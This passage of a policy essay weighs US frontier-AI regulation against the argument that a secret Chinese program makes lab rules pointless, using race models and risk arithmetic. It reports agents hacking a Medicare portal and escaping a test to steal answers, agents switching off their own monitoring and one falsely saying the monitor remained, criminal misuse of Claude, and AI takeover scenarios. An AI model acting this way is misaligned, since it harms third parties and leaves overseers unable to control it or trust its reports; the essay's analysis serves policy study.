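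Large companies also bear fixed costs more easily than small ones. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* cites studies that link Europe's privacy law to fewer new apps and more concentrated markets. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, blames Europe's lag mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration. Both explanations could be right. Nobody has a good figure for the total cost. The American Enterprise Institute's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* suggests billions of dollars across the economy but calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable".

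Conflict between state laws is a smaller problem for frontier labs than for makers of hiring tools. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center found that the California, New York and Illinois laws share their scope, definitions and main duties. Where reporting deadlines differ, a lab can usually comply by meeting the shortest one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

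Audits could cause more delay. The International Center for Law and Economics' *State approaches to AI regulation are a patchwork* warned that there were too few qualified auditors and that long waits would slow deployment. It was criticising an early version of the RAISE Act, and New York later dropped the audit requirement. But Illinois has now adopted one, and the six companies in the White House accord all have to find an auditor by the same day.

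Opponents also fear that mild rules will become harsh ones. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* describes mandates on frontier models spreading from state to state, and events have partly confirmed this fear. Illinois added the audits that California had left out. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September 2026 a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding safety standards written by the government, with compulsory audits.

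Lawmakers have also dropped some demands. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required labs to be able to shut their models down completely. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes this requirement. Where demands have grown, accidents explain much of the growth. Alexander argues that modest rules now could prevent a panicked overreaction later. Events in the summer of 2026 give his argument some support, because calls for tougher laws multiplied after models escaped from tests.

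### Waiting for permission

A rule that makes a lab wait slows it down more than one that requires it to write reports. Under a voluntary US framework that followed a June 2026 executive order, companies may give government testers a model up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). A Senate draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September, bipartisan talks on a bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

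Abiri reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023 while they completed a security assessment. He uses the case to show that Chinese companies are regulated too, but it also shows that a review can take as long as the American lead over China. Once the paperwork was standard, most later models passed within weeks. American drug regulators also cut their median review from 26.6 months to 9.9. A licensing system for AI would therefore probably be slowest in its first years, and even after it improved, it could take too long if it worked like drug approval.

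But delaying a model's release does not necessarily delay development. The lab already has the model and can train the next one while it waits. If the worry is that a secret program will build something more powerful, the model to compare it with is the best one in the United States, whether or not the public can buy it. The lab does lose some revenue that would have paid for chips.

Checks before a lab's own staff can use a model would slow the lab more, because labs now use their models to do research. In its letter to the Senate, the coalition asks for models to be examined before internal use as well as before public release. Suppose labs made a new generation every six months and had to wait 30 days before using it. If all research stopped during the wait, each generation would take seven months, cutting the labs' pace by a seventh. The actual slowdown would be smaller, since researchers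 could keep using the previous model.

### Slowing down alone

A rule requiring a slowdown would delay the labs by design. No law requires one. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Amodei has proposed pacing frontier AI development and that a new campaign, Team Human, wants an international agreement to slow AI down. An agreement that also bound China would not give away the lead if both sides complied.

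How much of its lead the United States loses by acting alone depends on how much its labs slow. If a rival is $L$ months behind and keeps its pace while the American labs cut theirs by a share $s$, the rival catches up after $L/s$ months. The catch-up times for a six-month lead are below.

| Cut in the American pace | Time until the rival draws level |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50 years |
| 10% | 5 years |
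| 25% | 2 years |
| 50% | 1 year |
| 100% (a pause) | 6 months |

A rival that relies on copying American models would take longer, and one with better methods of its own would take less time. If there is a secret program close to the best Chinese companies, the table would fit it fairly well. For a pause or a deep cut, premise 3 is plainly true, and the argument depends on whether the rival exists and what it would do.

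Disclosure duties don't belong in the table because they delay a lab once, by a few days, and barely change its pace afterwards. Someone can therefore oppose a one-sided moratorium because of China and still support SB 53 or outside audits, much as Johnson did in September. A pause would delay a lab by six months, but that is no reason to reject a law that delays it by five days.

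## Which dangers do lab rules reduce whatever a rival does?

Lab rules can reduce accidents in American labs and some crime committed with American models, whether or not a secret program exists. They can also make model weights harder to steal, which would hold back any program that depends on theft. But they can't stop a rival from building its own weapons or having its own accident. So premise 4 of the secret-program argument, that the harms would come from the secret program anyway, is close to true only for dangers that start abroad.

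That is what lab rules could do. The rules now in force would have made little difference in most of the documented cases.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent, assigned to research medical spending, first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent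 reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of earlier runs. The company didn't email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, and the agency's staff took another day and a half to notice the email. Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI's response, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

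As with the Hugging Face break-in, a rule that prevented this breach would have been just as useful with or without a secret program abroad. The same is true of a rule that prevents harm to a lab's own users. If an American chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, a secret program abroad doesn't make that advice any more or less dangerous.

State laws would probably not even have required a report. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs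 outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena were writing about the Hugging Face break-in, which was more serious. OpenAI's researchers had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking to measure how well the models could hack. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and stole the answers to their test from Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A California official told legislators that even this "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

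If the law had instead required labs to report any unauthorised access within 15 days of discovering it, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. That is a small improvement on a delay of 83 days, most of which passed before the security team had found anything. The report would have gone to California, so it would have helped Australia only if California had passed it on. A rule requiring labs to watch their internal agents more closely would have helped more than a deadline.

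There was more time to act in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, weeks before the attack. It later let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required yearly outside audits. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, thinks it could have led to measures that prevent such escapes. They may be right, but both have an interest in saying so, and a yearly audit could easily have missed what happened over a few weeks in May.

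### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents from October. In one, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had been instructed not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. In the other, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the monitoring so that the result would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that the monitor was still in place. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

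A lab would rely on monitoring to notice a more serious loss of control, so agents that remove it are a danger at home even when they do no other damage. These incidents also fit the state laws better than the break-ins do, because they happened during ordinary work and one agent gave a false account of the monitoring. OpenAI published both incidents, although a lab could argue that they didn't show a materially increased risk of catastrophe and so didn't have to be reported to anyone.

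A report comes too late to prevent the incident it describes. The obvious way to prevent incidents is with technical controls, such as denying agents permission to change the systems that monitor them. An outside auditor could check that a lab has done this, and Illinois now requires audits. The companies that signed the White House accord have also promised technical controls, but each will set its own minimum standards.

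Reports are still useful beyond the lab that files them. Ziosi describes an evidence dilemma, in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Outsiders can't see accidents in a secret program, so accidents at American labs are also the best available guide to what might go wrong there.

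### Crime with American models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of it was ordinary theft on a large scale. Anthropic suspects that several of the thieves were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One suspected affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same thief also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

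Anthropic's report doesn't show what share of such crime the company stops, because it covers only the most notable cases and the company can't count the ones it missed. Closing accounts also has limits. In one case, thieves used a key stolen from a victim to reach an AI service for about three weeks.

Crime differs from accidents because a criminal whom one lab turns away can try another model. Wiener concedes that anyone can already download countless models, many of them foreign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American lab's safeguards turn away 100 criminals who would otherwise have succeeded. If 60 of them switch to a free Chinese model and 30 succeed, the safeguards have prevented 70 crimes. If all 100 switch and 90 succeed, the safeguards have prevented only ten.

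How much lab rules reduce crime depends on how good the freely available models are. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was much worse than the best American models at turning browser flaws into working attacks, so a skilled hacker who had to switch to it would probably be less effective. A fraudster who only needs convincing emails might do just as well with a free model. Criminals can switch to openly released models, but a secret military program doesn't offer them its model, so its existence is hardly a reason to drop rules against criminal use.

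Anthropic voluntarily published a report that includes five biological cases in which researchers' work could have helped someone develop weapons. SB 53's duty to plan for catastrophic risks applies more naturally to these cases than to those involving stolen payment cards. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

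### Stolen weights

A careless lab could help a secret foreign program most by letting its technology be stolen. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Insiders had told them in an earlier investigation that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and one researcher described a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab".

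The brothers also write that until the labs are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose." They describe how China could win without ever being ahead. In their scenario, an American lab gets close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Chinese spies copy what they need and quietly sabotage the lab, and Chinese companies then finish building the superintelligence.

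It is hard to check how much of this is true, because most of the sources are anonymous and the brothers redacted parts of the published version. They told TIME about one case in which attackers stole intellectual property from the AI data centre of an unnamed leading American technology company. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes OpenAI's reply that claims about its own weaknesses "appear outdated". It also quotes Greg Allen of CSIS, who thinks Chinese intelligence services are far more capable than the criminal gangs that had already broken into Nvidia.

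The study's public cases include a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese companies, and a Chinese hacking group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff. These cases show that Chinese agents or companies want American secrets, but neither involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told Congress in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

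SB 53 requires labs to describe how they protect unreleased weights. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law as only partial on security and objects that it provides "disclosure of intentions" without proof that the protections work. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to secure them. Neither law would reliably have stopped a determined intelligence service at the data centre in the Harris study. Arnold and Llerena's proposal would at least make labs report the theft of a model before anyone is hurt, so that a government could learn that a rival had it.

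That would narrow the gap between what Washington and Beijing know about American labs. American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies have no such limit, so the Harris brothers suspect that Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than Washington does.

The study also suggests why companies might not fix the problem by themselves. A former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders knew about the risk but feared that better security would make them fall behind. The researcher had no inside knowledge of their thinking, but the incentive is real. A rule that required every lab to meet the same security standard would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Labs would need longer to comply with it than with a disclosure rule, perhaps much longer. But if the secret program depends on stolen models, the rule would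 hurt it more than it would hurt the labs.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 20% chance of building a frontier model by itself and an independent 30% chance of stealing one. Its chance of having one is then 44%. If better security halves the chance of theft, the total falls to 32%. People who think a Chinese program is likely to keep up by stealing should find security rules more attractive than most people do. The Harris brothers seem to hold this view while opposing a slowdown, since they want speed as well as security.

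Securing a model's weights wouldn't stop distillation, which uses only the model's answers. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation in September.

### Dangers that start abroad

No American lab rule applies if a Chinese military laboratory trains its own model and designs weapons with it, or if the laboratory's agents escape from a test. Reducing those dangers takes treaties, export controls or better defences, and a legislator who says SB 53 will reduce them is promising too much.

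Even so, foreign governments' projects sometimes rely on American models. Anthropic found attempts to use Claude for conventional weapons work, including missiles and armed drones, in three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The company's report also describes a Russian-speaking hacker whose methods match those of Russian state espionage. He had AI agents rebuild his malware until security software no longer detected it, and he targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Google reported similar attempts to misuse its Gemini models, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026).

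A state that has an equally good model of its own loses little when an American company shuts it out. These cases suggest that some of the people doing such work had no equally good model, or at least preferred Claude. They may not have had access to any secret models their governments had, so the cases are weak evidence about whether a secret program exists.

Rules about accidents at home can also help a country defend itself against attacks from abroad. When Services Australia finally read OpenAI's email, it confirmed the weakness in its server and worked on fixing it. A foreign hacker could have used the same weakness. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn other companies that might have such flaws.

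### How much is a safer home worth?

Some harms add up. A second hacked health agency is as bad as the first, so a rule that halves break-ins by American AI agents prevents the same amount of harm whatever foreign agents do. But a catastrophe that ends civilisation can happen only once, so the risk that a rival causes one reduces the value of safety at home.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that American labs have a chance $h$ of causing such a catastrophe and a rival's program has a chance $r$. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

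$$1-(1-h)(1-r).$$

If the home and rival risks are both 10%, the total is 19%. A rule that halves the home risk to 5% lowers the total to 14.5%. The total falls by 4.5 points, slightly less than the five-point drop in the home risk, because in some cases the rival would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

The rule could also make the rival more dangerous, for example by letting it take the lead. The rival's risk would have to rise from 10% to about 14.7% to cancel the whole gain. The table gives the same calculation for other starting levels of rival risk, with the home risk always falling from 10% to 5%.

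| Rival's risk | Total without the rule | Total with the rule | Rival's risk at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 19% | 14.5% | 14.7% |
| 50% | 55% | 52.5% | 52.6% |
| 90% | 91% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

If the rival's risk is 90%, halving the home risk moves the total only from 91% to 90.5%. The claim that lab rules are pointless is nearly true in that case, at least for this kind of catastrophe. A rise of about half a percentage point in the rival's risk would also cancel the gain.

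Few people would expect a disclosure rule to halve the risk from American labs. If it cut that risk from 10% to 9% while the rival's stayed at 10%, the total would fall from 19% to 18.1%. The rival's risk would have to rise to about 11% to cancel that gain. A rule that delays American labs by five days seems unlikely to add a full percentage point to the danger from a Chinese program. A long pause plausibly could, so the same arithmetic can favour a mild rule and go against a strict one.

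### When the two risks are linked

The calculation treats the two risks as independent, but they probably aren't, because both programs train models in similar ways. If such models turn out to be very hard to control, both programs are more likely to have an accident, and the world may suffer a Chinese one even if a rule prevents an American one.

Moderate overlap between the two programs' risks changes little. Suppose there is a 50% chance that control is hard, in which case each program has an 18% risk, and otherwise each has a 2% risk. Each program's overall risk is still 10%. Halving the home program's risk in both cases lowers the total from 18.4% to 14.2%, a gain of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 4.5 if the risks were independent.

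Strong overlap matters much more. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that control is nearly impossible and each program has a 90% risk, and that otherwise each has a risk of about 1%. Halving the home risk then lowers the total only from about 11.9% to 10.9%. In the extreme case, where the rival fails whenever the home labs do, the rule doesn't lower the total, even though the rival's risk is only 10%. Someone who thinks lab rules are pointless could therefore defend that claim better by arguing that the risks overlap strongly than by arguing that the rival is almost certain to cause a disaster.

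Lab rules can also lower the risk from a rival's program. Better security at home makes it harder for the rival to steal model weights, and a rival that copies American methods could copy American safety methods too, once labs publish them. If a rule halved the home risk from 10% to 5% and these effects also cut the rival's from 10% to 8%, the total risk would be 12.6% instead of 14.5%. An accident at home could also frighten a foreign government into being more careful, though that would be a bad way to reduce the risk.

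### If a rival loses control

Supporters of the secret-program argument can still reply that one uncontrolled AI abroad would undo every gain at home. They are right about the worst kind of accident, in which an AI escapes human control and gains dominance over states, because it would then matter little who had built it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could dominate the others, but that an escaped AI might take that position itself.

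But the calculation already includes this possibility as part of $r$. Home rules become nearly worthless only if a catastrophe caused by a rival is nearly certain, or if the same flaw would lead both programs to catastrophe. To cause one, a rival must first build a powerful enough system and then lose control of it. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance should put the rival's risk at 25%. Halving a 10% home risk then lowers the total from 32.5% to about 28.8%. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the first step is less likely in the near future.

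Someone may put the rival's risk at 90% because they believe nobody can control superintelligence. They should then put the home labs' risk about as high if those labs build it too. The total is near 99% if the risks are independent, and publishing safety plans won't change it much. This person has a strong reason to want both countries to stop and no reason to want American labs to hurry, since they expect whoever builds superintelligence first to lose control of it.

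Lab rules may also delay a catastrophe. If a rival's program is two years behind, a rule that prevents a catastrophe at home may give people two more years, even if the rival's own catastrophe is certain. They could use that time to reach an agreement or improve their defences.

A harder version of the reply is that an American AI under firm human control might detect and stop a runaway system from abroad. The labs' lead would protect everyone, and a rule that used up much of it would raise the danger from a rival's AI. This is a serious argument against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against requiring labs to secure their weights and stop their agents from switching off the monitors, because a stolen or uncontrolled American AI could not protect anyone. Rendall and colleagues accordingly urge the United States to improve safety both by itself and in cooperation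 with other countries.

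## Does restraint at home change what a rival does?

The secret-program argument assumes that a Chinese program will run at full speed whatever American labs do. That is probably too strong, because fear of being overtaken is one of the main reasons to hurry, and a program that copies American labs has less to copy when they slow down. But a rival would not necessarily slow down in return, and China's public record gives only modest grounds for expecting it to.

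### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, then chooses a safety level $s$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

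A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. When one team succeeds, each of the others gets $1-e$, where $e$ measures the hostility between teams. At $e=1$, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by about $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to the team, so the cut brings an average gain of $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the races that the team would have won anyway. Each team wins one race in $n$, so that cost is $\varepsilon/n$. The two balance when

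$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two bitterly hostile teams and $\mu = 1$, each settles at $s = 0.5$ and half of all races end in disaster. Both teams would do better if both were careful, but neither gains by being careful alone.

In this model, each team chooses its level of safety in response to the others, and less hostility between them makes everyone safer. If $\mu$ is 0.5, lowering hostility ($e$) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 75% to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could lower hostility by sharing discoveries or merging projects.

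Their surprising result is about information. The table applies their formulas to two teams. A larger $\mu$ means that ability matters more in the race and cutting corners matters less.

| Hostility $e$ | Range of ability $\mu$ | Risk if nobody knows any team's ability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
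| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when no team knows how strong any team is, including itself. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. A leader also has a reason to drop its precautions if it learns that a rival is close behind. A race in which every team knows every team's strength can be more dangerous than one in which each team knows only its own, though the reverse is true in the third row.

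Armstrong and colleagues' model gives no general reason to think that hidden rivals make a race more dangerous than open ones, but it fits a secret program poorly. It includes a case in which each team knows only its own ability, but not a one-sided case in which a secret Chinese program could test the American labs' public models while the labs learned nothing about its own. Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and so of any agreement to be careful.

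Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, changed two of the model's assumptions. In the original, the tiniest lead guarantees victory. They made a lead merely improve the odds, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. A common formula of this kind gives a team with a lead of $d$ a chance of winning of

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-md)},$$

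where $m$ is the decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is just over 52% if $m$ is 1, 73% if $m$ is 10 and almost 100% if $m$ is 100.

They found that open information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In other races, teams that learn they are far apart cut fewer corners, and this outweighs the extra corner-cutting by teams that learn they are close. Their second change let the losers cause disasters too, which the original model had ruled out. The more the losers' carelessness matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because losers tend to be weak teams that cut corners and partly because every team leaves some of the safety work to the others.

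People who make the secret-program argument usually expect a small lead in AI to be decisive. If they are right, revealing how close two programs are could make both less careful. If not, openness would usually help, and a government would have good reason to show rivals what its labs can do and ask for the same in return.

Hidden capabilities do make a joint slowdown harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its progress.

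A leader can also act differently because it overestimates a hidden rival. Emery and colleagues cite earlier work in which a team that overestimates its rival puts too much into speed, and they partly attribute the risks taken in building the first atomic bomb to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win the race if America slows down misjudge Beijing's capabilities.

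There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in AI races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. If governments behave the same way, a Chinese program that is far behind will take more risks, and slowing American labs slightly might make it more careful. But the American labs would then face more of the same pressure as their lead shrank. A game played by volunteers is also weak evidence of how two military powers would behave.

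### When precautions look like threats

A government that arms only to protect itself looks threatening to its neighbours, so they arm in response and everyone ends up less safe. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. American fear of a missile gap probably had this effect. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. The earlier American build-up was probably one reason, though the Soviet retreat in the Cuban missile crisis was another.

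Rendall and colleagues think AI could produce a severe security dilemma. Officials cannot count AI ability the way they count planes and missiles, and tests of it are often misleading, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. Either might also fear that the other was about to gain a permanent advantage, and historically that fear has led states to attack first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival over its data centres, but they think either might take the risk if the other's AI had visibly begun to improve itself rapidly.

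A large American lead might change China's conduct for the worse. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) warns that a lead Washington sees as a safety margin could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, a research group, which warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late.

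Whether one country's restraint encourages the other's depends on what the winner stands to gain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium, and finds that self-interest can favour the moratorium. A similar but simpler game, with invented numbers, shows why.

Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth $1-W$, and a catastrophe is worth 0, so $W$ is the winner's advantage. Each country that races adds an independent 30% chance of catastrophe. A country that races against one that pauses always wins. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning.

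| Winner's advantage $W$ | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Pause | Pause |
| 50% | Pause | Race |
| 70% | Race | Race |

When $W$ is 50%, a country gets 0.75 on average if both pause and 0.70 if it races alone, so it has no reason to cheat. If the rival races, however, the country does slightly better by racing too (about 0.37) than by pausing (0.35).

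With an advantage of 70%, each country races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is how people who favour racing usually see the matter. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, reject that view in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that its supporters overrate the prize and underrate the dangers, and that racing makes a country's opponent more likely to race too.

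Secrecy matters only in the middle row of the table, where the advantage is 50% and a country should pause if it thinks there is at least about a 26% chance that its rival is really pausing. With a 30% advantage, it should pause even if the rival is cheating, and with 70%, it will race even if it can verify the rival's pause. Secret programs therefore add little to the case of someone who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything, since on that belief a rival with no secret program would race too. They matter most to someone who thinks both countries would keep an agreement if each could trust the other.

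### What China says and does

China has restrained its own companies without waiting for America. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on their training data and on what their services may produce. Services that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment, which delayed Baidu's chatbot, and register their algorithms with the government. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

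These rules are evidence against the idea that Beijing will never slow a company down. They are weaker evidence about whether it would respond to American restraint, because the 2023 rules came into force two years before California passed its first law on frontier labs. The Chinese government acted for its own reason, to control what its citizens read. The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover military laboratories or models that a company uses only internally.

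Prominent Chinese figures have expressed differing views on AI. The minister of state security, whose job is to look for threats, published an article on AI in September 2026. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a warning about the technology. In December the computer scientist Gao Wen said, "Development is paramount." A government can worry about AI and still give priority to developing it, as the American government does.

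The response to Amodei's September essay was much more hostile. Besides calling for a slowdown, he had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). An editorial in the state-backed Global Times described it as a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026).

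Chinese state media are not neutral about Anthropic, an American company that wants to cut off China's chips, but one of their complaints is fair. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, who found it contradictory that Amodei wanted China to cooperate in slowing AI while he openly tried to widen the American lead. Amodei can hold both aims consistently, since a bigger lead would let American labs slow down more safely. But for Beijing, the chip controls that make this caution possible are themselves the threat, which is an example of the security dilemma.

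Before Trump and Xi met in September, Rapley (2026) guessed in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that Xi might answer a request to slow down by saying that a country worried about losing control of its AI should do something about it. The two presidents agreed on a system for reporting serious incidents to each other and talked again in November, but by early December neither government had promised to slow its labs.

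None of this evidence can show what China does in secret. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention even though the United States had already given up its program. Hostile statements are no better as evidence, because a government privately worried about AI might still attack an American plan that would reduce its supply of chips. Conduct that outsiders can check is more informative. China made a sacrifice when it delayed its own companies, whereas a warning in a journal requires almost none.

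### Does a slower leader mean a slower follower?

If American labs slowed down, a rival might slow down too without choosing to. Chinese companies learn from American ones by distilling their models, reading their research and hiring people who have worked with them. They also learn from American releases what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods and full reasoning hidden. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published a description of its training. Slower American labs would give Chinese companies fewer such demonstrations.

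In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic urges democracies "not to make it easier" for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026), Anthropic argues that the United States can lock in its advantage through 2028 if it closes the loopholes, and that otherwise American technology will help China catch up. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to cut off, so its view needs independent support.

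A small model shows how much could depend on copying. Let American labs advance at a pace $L$, which is 1 today. A follower advances at pace $a$ by its own efforts and gains a further $kG$ by copying, where $G$ is its lag in months. Copying adds more when the follower is further behind because there is more to copy. The lag stops changing when $a + kG = L$. If today's lag is a steady six months, then $k = (1-a)/6$, and after the labs slow to a new pace $L$ the lag settles at

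$$G = 6\,\frac{L-a}{1-a}\ \text{months}.$$

| Follower's pace without copying, as a share of today's American pace | Lag after a 10% American cut | Lag after a 25% cut | Lag after a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.2 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 4.8 months | 3 months | Shrinks towards zero |
| 75% | 3.6 months | Shrinks towards zero | Follower overtakes |
| 90% | Shrinks towards zero | Follower overtakes | Follower overtakes |

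A follower that copies American work, and could manage half the American pace by itself, would end up three months behind if the American pace were cut by 25%. The rival in the earlier slowdown calculation, which copied nothing, caught up in two years. Copying makes a moderate American slowdown much safer, but it doesn't protect a lead against a deep cut. Under a complete pause, any follower that can make progress by itself would eventually pull ahead.

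Today's lag of about six months is consistent with every row, so tilmanr and Schaeffer thought it was the wrong thing to measure. The important measure is the follower's own pace, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Leaders of Chinese companies say their firms lack chips more than ideas. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much compute for the same results. A company held back by chips may already have more ideas than it can try, in which case slower progress in America would not slow it much. But executives have a reason to emphasise chips, since complaining about export controls is easier than admitting to copying American work.

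The British estimate of the gap has shrunk since 2025, which also suggests that the follower doesn't rely wholly on copying. A follower that only copied should stay about the same distance behind, unless copying had become easier. Distillation may have made it easier, so the narrower gap doesn't settle the question either.

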